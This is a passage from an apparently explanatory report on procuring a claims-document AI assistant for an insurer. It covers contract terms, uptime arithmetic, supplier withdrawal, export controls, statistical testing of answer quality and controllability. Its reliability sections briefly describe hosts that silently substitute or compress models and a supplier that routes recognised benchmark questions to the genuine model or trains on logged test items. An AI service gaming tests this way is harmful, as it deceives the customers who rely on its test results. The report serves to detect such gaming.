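**Retention and training.** The software firm deletes every claims letter within 30 days, along with any passages, index entries, logs and answers derived from it, and trains no model on any of them. The firm is also responsible for its sub-processors. As evidence, it supplies a list of every place the data is stored, with the deletion setting for each. Twice a year an assessor picks 20 letters older than 30 days and searches for them in those places, including backups. The assessor also checks the signed training records for claims data, and the insurer tests each release for the numbers it planted. If a letter turns up, the firm deletes it and reports why it had not been deleted. If the firm has trained a model on letters, it withdraws that version, because deleting the files would leave their contents in the weights.

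To protect its letters during processing, the insurer releases their key only to servers whose signed report matches a measurement that the assessor has approved. This check applies each time a server starts, with no exceptions for urgent repairs, and a server that does not match is automatically refused the key. The evidence consists of the log from the insurer's own key service, the assessor's report on the source code, and the cloud provider's confirmation of which data centre houses each chip.

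**Weights.** The software firm's cloud provider lets nobody read or copy the firm's fine-tuned weights unencrypted, and reports any unauthorised copy within 24 hours. In a proposal for legislation on advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised exfiltration of weights from the largest developers' models as a critical safety incident, and a contract can make the same event reportable for much smaller models. The provider gives the firm a list of everyone who can administer the machines and a log of their access. Once a year, testers chosen by the firm try to extract the weights, and the firm receives their full report. If they succeed, the provider has 30 days to fix the weakness and pass a second test. If it doesn't, the firm may move its weights elsewhere at the provider's expense.

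## Keeping the service and its supply going: availability

The insurer needs one requirement covering whether the document assistant answers today, and another covering whether the software firm can still get the model, chips and other components next year. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor because of Cursor's new owner, not because of a technical problem.

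### Whether the service answers today

Uptime is the share of time that a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% uptime allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year and 99.5% allows 43.8 hours.

The large model suppliers publish uptime figures on their status pages. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) reported the following, with the last column converting each percentage into hours over 90 days:

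| Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Anthropic, API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Anthropic, claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| Anthropic, claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| OpenAI, APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
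| OpenAI, ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. They cover different periods, and OpenAI warns that a customer's availability may vary because its figures aggregate across all subscription tiers, models and types of error. Its API figure covers 12 components. If a supplier weighted 12 components equally and one failed for 12 hours, the average would show one hour of downtime, but a customer who needed that component would have lost it for 12 hours.

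Other ways of counting make availability look much worse. According to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), OpenAI had at least one open incident, of any severity and in any product, during 60% of the hours in July 2026 and 9% in August. This measure exaggerates the problem because it counts a minor fault in one feature as much as a total failure. The insurer would get a better measure by having its own program send the assistant a short test question every minute and record whether the right answer comes back in time.

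Recovery time is how long a service takes to return after a failure, and it depends on what counts as returning. Anthropic posted its first notice of an outage at 01:26 UTC on 3 October 2025, according to its incident log, *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025). It announced a fix at 02:39, reported all services back at 03:47 and posted its closing message at 05:16. Recovery took 1 hour 13 minutes, 2 hours 21 minutes or 3 hours 50 minutes, depending on which message marks the end of the outage. A contract should count the service as restored when the customer's own test questions succeed again.

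A service can also be running and still reject a customer's requests. Suppliers set rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text a customer may send per minute. Suppose that after a storm 200 claims handlers each ask a question every two minutes, and each question comes with 20,000 tokens of policies and letters. Together they need two million tokens a minute. If the software firm's limit with its model supplier is one million, half the questions fail while the status page shows no fault. The firm probably shares one limit among all its customers, and after a storm every insurer in the region will use the assistant on the same morning. The insurer should ask for a guaranteed rate at peak load as well as an uptime figure.

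A service-level agreement is the part of a contract that sets the promised uptime, how it is measured and the compensation for missing it. The measured uptime depends heavily on how the agreement defines downtime. *Claude suffers two outages in one day* (Hindustan Times) reports that Claude had outages on 13 November 2026 from 09:58 to 11:58 UTC and from 13:09 to 15:38. If all of that time counts, the 4 hours 29 minutes reduce uptime for the month to 99.38%. But in the first outage users could not log in to claude.ai and Claude Code, and in the second Anthropic described the services as degraded. If the agreement counts only complete failure, almost none of that time might qualify as downtime.

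The compensation is usually a credit against the next bill and has little to do with the customer's loss. In a hypothetical case, an insurer paying $20,000 a month would receive a 10% credit, or $2,000, for an outage that idled 200 claims handlers for four and a half hours. At $30 an hour, the lost work time would cost the insurer $27,000.

### Chains of components and spare suppliers

To answer a question, the assistant needs its login service, its cloud servers, its search index and its language model. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the share of time when all four work is:

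0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.996

The assistant is then down for 0.4% of the year, or about 35 hours, even though each supplier kept its promise of less than nine hours of downtime. If the firm promises the insurer 99.9% availability because each of its suppliers promises the same, it will probably break that promise.

A spare supplier has the opposite effect, because the service fails only when both suppliers are down. Suppose the firm can use either of two hosted models, each with 99.5% uptime. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. That is about 13 minutes a year, compared with 43.8 hours for one supplier.

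Real suppliers are not fully independent. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. Let u be the share of time for which each supplier is down, and β the fraction of that downtime whose cause hits both at once. Then:

share of time when both are down = βu + (1 − β)²u²

The term βu is the shared downtime, and the other is the chance that separate faults coincide. With u = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052, or about 4.6 hours of downtime a year.

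| Arrangement | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One supplier at 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Two suppliers, no shared causes | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers, a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
| Three suppliers, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 4.4 hours |

Shared causes account for nearly all of the 4.6 hours. A third supplier with the same weaknesses would save about 11 minutes a year, while halving the shared fraction would save more than two hours. The shared fraction of one tenth is only an illustration, and the firm can estimate its own by comparing its two suppliers' outage records, though a year or two of records will contain few joint failures.

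A single fault can disrupt several AI suppliers at once. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reported that during a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had errors in the connectors that let their models read a customer's Microsoft 365 mail and files. A firm that had both suppliers ready would still have lost that function. Anthropic had wider outages the following day but did not attribute them to Microsoft, so the timing is not evidence of a common cause. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, blocked access to both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours.

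Suppliers can also be linked in less visible ways. Large cloud providers resell models from several developers, so a firm that gets models from two developers through the same cloud could lose both if that cloud fails. Two suppliers may run on accelerators from the same maker, and a faulty driver could then affect both. An outage can also spread when the failed supplier's customers all move to the other one and exceed its capacity.

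Using two models from one developer gives even less protection. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) covers 78 minutes in which Anthropic's Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models all had elevated error rates at the same time. Software that switched from Opus to Sonnet after an error would have gained little. Reaching the same model through an outside cloud platform may help more. In mid-November, Anthropic (2026) listed Claude on these platforms as a separate component of its status page, and it was operational while claude.ai was degraded.

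### Whether the component can be had next year

A supplier may retire an old model to free its chips for a new one. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them in its API for the time being. ChatGPT users who worked with GPT-4o had 15 days to adapt, while companies using it through the API had longer. The insurer should therefore ask which retirement date applies to the way its supplier accesses the model.

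Unlike retirement, withdrawal follows a problem and may come without notice. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her. Google kept the model available through its API. Gemma is also open-weight, so anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

Commercial refusal is the hardest of these to foresee, because it can depend on a deal between other companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of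 service, because of past breaches by Elon Musk's companies. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided, and withheld future models in the meantime.

The shutoff did not happen. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that OpenAI temporarily extended access on 12 November itself, without saying for how long. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, adds the GPT-6 family, and strengthens the protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

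Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor thus spent 96 days unsure whether they would keep access. Those who moved away before November went through an unnecessary switch, but they could not have known that. Cursor was in a stronger position because it already offered models from several developers. Its chief executive said OpenAI's share was 5%, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) also reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

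The same thing could happen to the document assistant if a larger company bought the software firm. The insurer can ask in advance which of the firm's supply contracts a new owner would put at risk.

### Restrictions by governments

A state can block trade in a component even when both supplier and consumer want it. The United States changed its export controls on accelerators twice in 2026, loosening them once and tightening them once. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Some of the conditions published in the Federal Register protect supply for American buyers. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States.

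On 16 November the bureau released an interim rule that covers rented computing as well as shipped chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world need a licence if the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the performance threshold at about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.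 The bureau planned for the rule to take effect on 19 November.

The rule can affect chips that are already installed. A data centre that later starts to provide the restricted access needs authorisation at that point, and operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant exception to that guidance. A company that had planned its supply around the old guidance would have to revise its plans.

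A software firm that runs an assistant on a few dozen chips would not reach the threshold by itself. The rule is more likely to affect it indirectly, for instance if its cloud provider in Singapore has to wait for a licence before adding capacity. Data centres will probably also ask who owns the firm, because they now need to know this about their customers.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre found that organisations increasingly rely on open-source libraries, cloud infrastructure and outside models that they do not control. This dependence matters more because only a few companies make the leading models and the chips that run them. Apparently separate supply chains therefore rely on the same suppliers further up.

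NVIDIA makes most of the accelerators used for AI. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open, The Next Web reported. A firm that relies on downloaded models as a backup in case of trouble with hosted ones may then depend on NVIDIA for the model files, the chips and the Safetensors format. A commercial dispute with NVIDIA or a government order against it could affect all three.

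The purchase may also improve availability, since Hugging Face gains an owner that can pay for its security and storage. But a public promise of openness gives the software firm no enforceable right. It makes sense for the firm to keep a copy of the weights on its own disks whatever NVIDIA intends, because this removes much of this dependence at little cost.

### Fallbacks and how they fail

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails in a real switch |
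|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | A second contract, and repeated testing of every release on both models | It shares a cause with the first, or its rate limit is too low for full traffic |
| Local fallback: an open-weight model on machines the firm controls | Accelerators that stand idle, staff who can run them | It answers less well, or cannot handle a busy day |
| Stored copies of weights, libraries and search index | Disk space and occasional test runs | The copy is incomplete, or no suitable machine is free |
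| Notice period | A higher price or a longer commitment | Notice is shorter than the time needed to replace the component |

The cost of a local fallback depends on whether it runs all the time. Suppose the insurer rents a server for $20 an hour during a 40-hour week, which comes to $41,600 a year. If the server prevents as much downtime as the second supplier did in the calculation above, and outages fall evenly over the week, it saves about 9.3 working hours a year, at a cost of roughly $4,500 per hour saved. An hour without the assistant costs the insurer $6,000 if all 200 handlers sit idle, but only $3,000 if they can read policies by hand at half their usual speed. Manual work may therefore be the better fallback for short outages, provided that staff still know how to do it. To protect against permanent loss of a model, the insurer can store the weights cheaply and rent machines only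 when it needs them.

A firm that stores its own copy of a model can still become unable to use it. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying CNBC, reported that Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees' report proposes banning these models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a ban, a firm would keep its copy but could not use it for those purposes.

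Fallbacks often cover only part of the original service. Cursor's users facing the November shutoff could connect their own OpenAI API keys. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would work for chat and supported agent requests, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or the command-line tool. Users would also have to pay OpenAI separately, since a ChatGPT subscription does not include API use.

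Switching models would cause similar problems for the document assistant. The firm wrote its system prompt for one model, and another may ignore parts of it or format page references differently. If the firm also replaces the model that finds relevant pages, it has to rebuild the search index. The insurer may not have approved the second supplier to receive claims letters. These problems take days or weeks to solve, so the firm has to solve them before an outage.

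Even a fallback that works perfectly takes time to start. If the 43.8 hours of yearly downtime come from 30 outages, three of them shared, and each switch takes ten minutes, switching during the other 27 adds 4.5 hours. That roughly doubles the 4.6 hours in the table. The firm can shorten the delay by sending a small share of ordinary questions to the second model every day, which also reveals an expired key or a low limit before the firm needs the fallback.

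### Availability requirements for the assistant

For the service itself, the insurer could require that the assistant answer 99.5% of its test questions correctly within 20 seconds, on weekdays from 07:00 to 19:00. In a month with 22 weekdays, this allows about 79 minutes of failure. The software firm is also responsible for its suppliers' outages, and must restore service within an hour each time. The insurer's log is the evidence of compliance. The insurer receives a credit for each month in which the firm misses the target, and can end the contract without penalty after three such months in a year.

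To protect future supply, the insurer can require the firm to show once a year that it can replace its main model within 30 days, by running the assistant on the replacement and passing the same 400-case test used for acceptance. If the firm fails this exercise, it has 60 days to repeat it, after which the insurer may start moving its work elsewhere at the firm's expense. A long notice period offers less protection because the firm cannot pass on more notice than it receives. Cursor got 76 days' notice from OpenAI. If the firm needs 90 days to choose, adapt and test another model, its promise of six months' notice is worth little. The firm must also report any retirement notice, cancellation or change of ownership that affects a listed component within two working days.

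## Testing that the product keeps working as promised: reliability

A document assistant that is genuine, unaltered and online can still give worse answers than the software firm promised. The firm's tests may not have covered the insurer's kinds of claims, or a new version may be worse than the last. If the assistant uses a hosted model, the host may have changed how it runs the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists what a host can do without changing the model's name: quantize it, fine-tune it, watermark its text, add safety filters, rewrite prompts, change the settings for choosing words, or route requests to a related model.

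None of these changes produces an error message, so the insurer can detect them only by testing the answers, which takes more test cases than one might expect.

### What hosts actually serve

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is the address at which a host offers one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the same models themselves and compare the answers.

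In the main test, they gave each endpoint the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected about ten continuations of each. They did the same with Meta's weights. Language models choose words partly at random, so two identical copies also give different texts. The researchers therefore measured whether texts from the two sources differ more than texts from a single source do:

distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

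S is the average similarity of two continuations of the same opening, measured as the share of positions where they have the same character. If reference texts agree with each other at 30% of positions, host texts agree with each other at 30%, and reference texts agree with host texts at 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the host runs the reference model, all three similarities are equal apart from chance, and the distance is close to zero. Comparing the reference model with itself many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

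The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. All four of Perplexity's failed every test, and one was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The flagged endpoints' answers were different but not necessarily worse. On a programming task, the distance correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

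Newer evidence suggests that hosts seldom replace a whole model. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models from their one-word answers and matched 92 of 96 endpoints to the advertised model. One of the others, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched a Qwen model from a different developer. Unofficial resellers are much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers that do not document where they get their access, and 11 failed an identity check. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the resellers' versions. The software firm can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or a host with a documented source.

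Compression is harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of compressed ones, but the programs were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model doesn't help, because models can rarely identify their own precision and a hidden instruction can make them give a false name. In many cases, benchmark scores barely changed. Compressing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 8 bits lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.17% to 77.84%. A change that barely affects scores may do little harm, which is partly good news for the insurer. But the same compression lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on mathematics problems from 20.43% to 15.24%, so the harm depends on the model and the task.

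A host can also send only some of the requests to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model, the equality test did no better than chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) improves on this by asking endpoints for random numbers and strings, which models produce in recognisable patterns. When 30% of requests went to another model whose patterns were different enough, the method detected it 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests.

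Their method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that serve the same model, because the hosts compress it differently or run it on different software. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found little association between its measures of deviation and accuracy on difficult science questions, although with only seven service routes it could have missed a moderate one. *DiFR* (2025) compared five hosts of a small Llama model with reference copies and found that two matched their advertised precision and three diverged further, but it warns against treating divergence as a measure of quality. These tests are useful for checking a supplier's promise about which model it runs, but the insurer has to test separately, on its own claims, whether the answers are good enough.

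### Faults that nobody intended

A host can make a model worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer texts | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
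| A wrong setting on servers with one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely words became likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| New code exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chip | Late August to 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

The first fault affected customers unevenly, which the average share of affected requests does not show. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

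Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults occurred. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after weeks of complaints. Comparing hashes of the weights would not have revealed the faults, which were in the surrounding software and settings.

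In spring 2026, the model and the API stayed the same but the product around them changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The software firm could make the same mistake with one sentence in its system prompt, so the insurer should treat a changed prompt as a new version.

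### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence

Suppliers usually support claims of quality with scores on public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was among the best known until OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One test, for example, accepted only solutions that used a particular function name, which the problem never mentioned. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500.

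OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems, evidently because they had seen those problems in training. The flawed tests lower a model's score and the leaked solutions raise it, and a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell how large either effect is.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The pass rate of leading models on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if, for instance, the tests don't detect an incomplete solution.

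These benchmarks were widely used, and experts had checked the first before its release. The insurer has even less reason to rely on a score from the software firm's own unpublished test. Even from a sound benchmark, the insurer would learn little about how well the product finds exclusions in a marine policy.

### Defining the task and sampling from real use

The insurer first describes the task in a sentence: given a claims letter and a policy, the assistant names the clause that decides the claim and the page it is on. The insurer then decides what counts as a failure. Naming the wrong clause or inventing one clearly counts, and taking longer than 20 seconds to answer may count too. If the assistant says it is unsure and refers the case to a person, the insurer might count this separately, since it takes extra time but does not mislead anyone. The insurer has to make these choices before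 the test, or each side will later argue for the way of counting that suits it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research institute, divides reliability into five areas: standard cases, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty, and controlling change over time. For the assistant, robustness cases could be crooked scans and letters full of spelling mistakes.

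The insurer should draw test cases at random from recent claims, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to choose clear or memorable ones. Suppose 90% of its claims are household claims, on which the assistant is right 96% of the time, and 10% are marine claims, on which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%. If the insurer tested only household claims, it would report 96%.

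A random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 marine claims. Even if the assistant got all 40 right, its failure rate on marine claims could be as high as 7%. The insurer can instead draw 200 claims of each kind, report the two results separately, and give household claims nine times the weight of marine claims when it calculates the overall figure.

### How many cases support a claim

As in the search for a backdoor's trigger, the chance that n independent cases all miss a failure that occurs at rate p is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for a failure rate of 1%, a test without failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower:

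0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The insurer therefore needs 299 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the failure rate approximates the number of cases needed.

The insurer needs a longer test if it wants to allow for some failures. It can accept one failure in 473 cases, or two in 628, and still claim a failure rate below 1%. But it must fix the number of cases beforehand, because a firm that can keep adding cases until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of passing with an inadequate product.

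The insurer's acceptance test requires at least 380 right answers out of 400, or 95%. By the same reasoning, a score of exactly 380 supports only the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the product's true accuracy is about 93% or better. A product with a true accuracy of 93% would still pass about 7% of the time, and one with exactly 95% would fail almost half the time. To pass reliably, a firm needs a product that is right about 97% of the time.

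These figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the work the assistant will do, that the product does not change during the test, and that the grading is correct. They cover only failures that ordinary claims can reveal, which excludes a backdoor with a secret trigger.

The cases must be independent as well. If the 400 questions cover 40 policies, ten for each, an assistant that misreads one policy may fail all ten of its questions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per policy and ρ is the correlation between results on the same policy. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 400 questions provide only about as much information as 143 independent ones.

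### Comparing two versions

When the firm releases a new version, the insurer wants to know whether it is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one 87%. If the insurer tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases it needs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. With 400 cases per version, the test would miss the fall about three times in four. A test of that size reliably detects only a much larger drop, from 90% to about 83%. If the insurer needs to detect only a fall, not an improvement, about 1,400 cases per version are enough.

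A paired test is much cheaper. The insurer runs the same cases on both versions and looks at those where one version is right and the other wrong. Two versions of a product usually succeed and fail on mostly the same cases, so there is less random variation to hide the difference. The saving depends on how often they disagree:

| Cases that one version gets right and the other wrong | Cases needed to detect a fall from 90% to 87% |
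|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 7% | about 610 |
| 9% | about 780 |
| 20%, as for unrelated products | about 1,780 |

The table assumes the same 5% and 80% as before. Pairing also reduces grading. If both versions name the same clause on the same page, they are either both right or both wrong, so an expert needs to read only the cases where their answers differ. For two similar versions, there may be a few dozen such cases out of 430.

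Because the assistant chooses words partly at random, the same version can also give different answers to the same case. The insurer can run the old version twice on the same cases to find out how often this happens. The insurer can run both versions on the same new cases only while the old version is still available, which is one reason to ask for version pinning.

Both designs miss very small faults. Suppose that misrouting in a case like Anthropic's lowered accuracy from 90% to 40% on the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and a customer would need about 90,000 cases per sample to detect the drop. At the peak of 16%, accuracy would fall by 8 points and about 290 cases would be enough, but the customer would have to run them during that peak hour. It is cheaper to have a program search all answers for symptoms such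 as foreign characters or missing page numbers.

### Graders that are models and suppliers that know the test

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so companies often use a language model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose it rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% then appears as a fall from 89.2% to about 86.6%, and the insurer needs about 2,400 cases per version instead of 1,770 to detect it. The zero-failure test is affected more, because the grader would report about six failures in 299 cases even if the assistant made none. A person therefore has to check every answer the grader rejects.

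People also need to check some of the answers a model grader accepts, since it may overlook the same things as the model it grades. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro allows a rough comparison between model and human reviewers. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 34.1%. The largest gap was in tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups can make mistakes, but the figures suggest that the agents were too lenient. If an insurer has experts grade 200 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, it can estimate both of the grader's error rates for its own task. A grader from a different developer is also less likely to overlook the same things as the assistant.

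A supplier that knows the test can pass it and still do the real work badly. Cai and colleagues describe a host that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder by using ordinary questions and sending each only once. The insurer's test questions look like its daily work, so it can send them from ordinary staff accounts, mixed in with real claims.

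The insurer's test cases still don't stay secret, because running them sends every question to the software firm's servers. A dishonest firm could find the questions in its logs and fine-tune on them, and an honest one might train on them by accident if it uses customer data for training. The insurer can keep the correct answers to itself and use new cases for important decisions.

### Testing at each update and watching for drift

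A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The firm should run it before any change reaches the claims handlers, including changes to the system prompt, the search index or the host. Besides the paired sample, the test can include a short list of cases that the assistant once got wrong and the firm has since fixed. One failure on that list is enough to hold back the update, because the firm doesn't use the list to estimate an average.

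Frequent testing produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing twelve monthly updates gives a 46% chance of at least one in a year. If a result is close to the limit, the insurer can repeat the test on fresh cases before rejecting the version.

Testing at updates misses changes that nobody announces. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect them. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single word from 189 endpoints of ten providers and looked for shifts in these probabilities that were large compared with each endpoint's usual variation. They asked some providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes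 regularly.

This method works only if the API returns log probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them. An alarm also doesn't show whether the answers have become worse. The software firm can use an alarm as a signal to run the expensive test on real tasks, and should have to tell the insurer when that happens.

The insurer can monitor answer quality by checking a small sample each week. Suppose the assistant is normally right 90% of the time and an expert checks 100 random answers each week. If the insurer investigates whenever fewer than 81 are right, it will have a false alarm about once every ten years. It would detect a fall to 80% accuracy within about two weeks on average, but a fall to 87% could go unnoticed for more than six months. If the insurer also pooled each quarter's 1,300 answers, it would detect the smaller fall over 90% of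 the time, provided the 90% baseline is accurate.

The score on the weekly sample can also fall because the claims have changed, for example after a storm or a change in policy wording. To check whether the claims or the product changed, the insurer can rerun a fixed set of older cases. If only the weekly score falls, the claims have probably changed, but if both scores fall, the product probably has. If only the score on the old cases rises, the supplier may have tuned the product to them.

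The insurer can use these methods to strengthen its acceptance requirement. It keeps the 400 cases and the threshold of 380 for the first version. For each later version, it runs at least 600 fresh cases on both the old and the new version, and the firm must keep the old one available until the results are in. If the new version is significantly worse, overall or on marine claims, the insurer stays on the old one. The firm must also report any change of model, precision, prompt or host before it takes effect. If the insurer finds an unreported change, it may repeat the full acceptance test at the firm's expense.

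## Who can change, stop or replace the product: controllability

The insurer can respond to worse answers from a new version of the document assistant only if it can keep the old version, switch the assistant off or buy another one. In procurement, controllability means having these powers over a particular product. Chinese standards and debates about technological sovereignty use the word more broadly, to mean also that neither a supplier nor a foreign state can use the product as leverage over its user.

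A product can be controllable in one sense but not the other. A software firm in the insurer's own country may still force an update on the insurer overnight. A foreign open-weight model running on the insurer's own machines changes only when the insurer changes it, though new releases may stop.

### Freedom from a supplier's hold

GB/T 36630, the evaluation standard from the Standardization Administration of China, covers the broader meaning of controllability. Its three user rights concern the user's data, the user's product and the choice of products. To protect the first two, the standard requires a product to handle data and allow remote control only as its supplier has declared. Evaluators score a product's supply on the supplier's core team and delivery management, whether the product's core components are themselves controllable, and whether every link in its supply chain is traceable.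 They score maintenance on how promptly and for how long the supplier can provide service, and on how it treats the user's data until the data is destroyed. The user applies for the evaluation, and the supplier provides samples and documents. Evaluators must score similar products by the same rules.

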